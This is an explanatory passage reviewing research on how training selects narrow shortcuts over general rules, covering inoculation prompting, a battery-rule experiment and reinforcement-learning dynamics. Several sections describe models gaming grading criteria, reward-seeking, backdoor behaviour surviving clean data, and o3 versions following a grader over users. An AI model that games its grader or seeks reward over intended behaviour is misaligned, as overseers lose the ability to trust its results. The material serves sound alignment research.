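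The researchers compare this with the Rescorla–Wagner model of conditioning in animals. If a light and a tone always precede food together, a strong association between the light and food limits what the animal learns about the tone. Presenting the light without food weakens that association, so the animal can then learn more about the tone. Something similar may have happened with Xie and Alanwar's robot policy, which did not use a coloured square even though it was perfectly reliable. A network could start using a feature it had ignored if later data makes the competing feature unreliable.

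The same thing can happen with inoculation prompting, a safety technique in which developers take training examples of unwanted behaviour and add an instruction that asks for it, hoping that the model won't show the behaviour without the instruction. Clarke and colleagues did this with answers that gamed the stated grading criterion. A model trained only on those examples gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under the instruction, up from 4.3% before training. When they mixed in clean answers under an ordinary instruction, the rate rose to 15.7% under the instruction that asked for gaming but stayed at 4.5% under the ordinary one. These percentages come from the point in each run where misalignment was highest, so they overstate a typical result, but every run had the same number of training steps.

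The experiments used small models and data built for the purpose. Earlier studies mostly found that clean data weakened a backdoor or left it unchanged. In those that also tried the bad data alone, the model had already learned the behaviour, so the new effect may be limited to bad data that is too weak to work by itself. Even so, a developer who screens a suspicious batch by testing it on its own could find nothing wrong with it.

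### Two procedures that pass the same practice questions

A training set can also be free of bad examples and still leave a narrow procedure looking as good as the general one. Xu (2026), in *A Cost That Practice Accuracy Hides*, studied a language model with 2 billion weights that learned two invented rules about a fictional battery. One rule gives the charge the battery can deliver at a current *I*:

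usable charge = rated charge × (1 − *k* × √(*I*/*I*₀))

A larger current leaves less usable charge. Xu had the model write its own training answers to 128 practice questions. In one version the prompt contained only the rules, and in the other it also contained a worked solution to each question. Xu kept the answers with a correct final result and trained the model on them with the rules and solutions removed.

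Every practice question involved a single stretch of constant current, but the test also included questions with two stretches. Suppose a battery with a rated charge of 20 ampere-hours starts 70% full, with *k* = 1/6 and *I*₀ = 4 amperes. It delivers 9 amperes for 35 minutes and then 16 amperes for 15 minutes. Its usable charge is 15 ampere-hours in the first stretch and 13.3 in the second, so it ends 5% full. Someone who used the first stretch's usable charge for both would get 8.3%, although the same method gives the right answer to every practice question.

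The table shows accuracy after six passes through the training answers. "New values" means the test used quantities that never appeared in the practice questions.

| Test | Trained on answers written from the rules alone | Trained on answers written with worked solutions |
|---|---|---|
| One stretch | 86.1% | 83.3% |
| One stretch, new values | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Two stretches | 59.0% | 34.7% |
| Two stretches, new values | 58.3% | 23.6% |
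| Working backwards to find a constant in the rule | 66.7% | 50.0% |

The two models performed almost identically on questions like the practice ones, but the model trained on worked solutions did much worse when it had to apply a rule twice. It also generated 2.6 times as much text for each correct answer on the two-stretch questions. A developer who tested only questions like the practice ones would probably have chosen the worked solutions, because they made the training answers shorter and cheaper to produce.

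Some of the gap came from a difference in the amount of training text. Answers written with a worked solution were shorter, so six passes through them contained 44% less text. Ten passes made the amounts of text nearly equal and narrowed the gap on two-stretch questions from 24.3 to 16.3 points. With a second, independently generated set of training answers, the gap was 14.6 points after six passes and 6.2 points when the amounts of text were about equal. The 6.2-point gap is small enough that it could be due to chance. The worked solutions seem to have hurt performance, but it is uncertain by how much.

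Xu's explanation is that the model answers through a mixture of two routes, a general one that applies the rule and a narrow one that works only on questions like the practice ones. Suppose the training answers strengthen the general route with a factor α and the narrow route with a factor β. In a simplified version of gradient descent, the two routes then contribute in the ratio α² to β² throughout training. Where the narrow route fails, at most a share

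α² / (α² + β²)

of the practised output remains. If the ratio is 3 to 1, three-quarters remains, and if it is 1 to 1, half does. The output on practice questions can be the same in both cases, and more training on the same answers doesn't change the ratio.

Before testing the new values, Xu recorded several predictions. One was that the narrow route might depend on having a single stretch rather than on particular numbers. If so, both models would handle new values equally well on one-stretch questions, but the gap on two-stretch questions would persist. The results matched this prediction. Xu also predicted that showing the model only the final answer would work about as well as showing it only the rules, but that prediction failed. The account is therefore plausible, but the experiment doesn't identify which property of the worked solutions caused the harm.

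Both models were trained on the same questions, so the difference came from how the answers were written. A one-stretch procedure answered every training question correctly, so neither training set could rule it out. Questions with two stretches would have ruled it out, because the procedure gets them wrong.

### When the strategy that always works is seeking reward

Reinforcement learning makes this problem harder. The model has no correct answers to imitate, so it tries something, a grader gives it a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known shortcut. A game-playing agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run right instead of looking for the coin.

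Moving the coin around would rule out running to the right, but not a strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that, because this succeeds wherever the coin is. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, calls such a strategy reward-seeking and distinguishes it from reward-hacking, which means earning a high reward through actions the designers did not intend. A reward-seeking model might notice that it could cheat on a programming test, reason that the grader would probably catch it, and do the work honestly, which is exactly the behaviour the designers wanted.

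More varied environments may even favour reward-seeking, a hypothesis that the blog post *Physics of RL* proposes and explores with a toy model. In the model, reward-seeking can start out much rarer than other strategies and still dominate after training if the environments are diverse enough.

A simplified calculation shows how this could happen even if the total amount of training stays the same. Suppose each round of training doubles the weight of every strategy that earns a reward in that round, and that a local habit, such as running to the right, starts out 1,000 times as likely as reward-seeking.

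- With 20 rounds in one environment, both strategies double 20 times, and the habit remains 1,000 times as likely.
- With ten rounds in each of two environments that reward different habits, each habit doubles ten times. Reward-seeking succeeds in both environments and doubles 20 times, which is enough to catch up.
- With five rounds in each of four environments, each habit doubles only five times, and reward-seeking ends up about 33 times as likely as any of them.

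This assumes that reward-seeking carries over perfectly between environments and earns as much as the local habits do.

This argument applies to any general strategy, not only reward-seeking, because variety favours strategies that work in many environments. A reader of *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic is one such strategy, and the intended behaviour may be another. A strategy that is already common at the start of training also has an advantage, because it needs a smaller increase to become dominant. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, by the research group Geodesic, calls this kind of advantage "rich-get-richer".

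Testing such arguments requires measuring how training changes each trait. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers report verifying it in several training set-ups and models.

A related framework uses an equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation. Suppose a training step multiplies the probability of each output by a weight *w* and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. If *s* is 1 for outputs that show the trait and 0 for the rest, the share of outputs with the trait changes by

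covariance of *w* and *s* ÷ average *w*

If 10% of outputs show the trait and their weight is 1.2, compared with 1 for the others, the share rises to 11.8%. The trait only has to be more common among the outputs that earn higher reward, even if it doesn't cause that reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) showed this in a small simulation where a hidden quality determined the reward. Traits positively correlated with this quality spread, negatively correlated ones declined, and the equation matched the changes very closely.

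Evidence that reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking in large models is mixed. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark and colleagues took four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training, and taught each version that its grader preferred one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions followed the grader's preference more. But in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), vigji tried the method on the open model Olmo 3, before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Both studies compared stages of training rather than more and less varied environments, so they don't directly test the hypothesis about variety.

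Reinforcement learning can also spread traits that designers want. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that models rewarded for beneficial behaviour in realistic scenarios improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas outside the training. This is compatible with the argument about variety, because good behaviour earned the reward throughout. But a model that behaved well only because the grader rewarded it would have earned the same reward.

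With ordinary training examples, a designer can separate a rule from a shortcut by adding a case where they differ and supplying the right answer. In reinforcement learning, the grader's scores determine what counts as right. If the grader always rewards the intended behaviour, a competent model that seeks reward will behave as intended throughout training, so training never penalises its reward-seeking. If the grader sometimes makes mistakes, the two strategies differ only in cases where reward-seeking scores higher.
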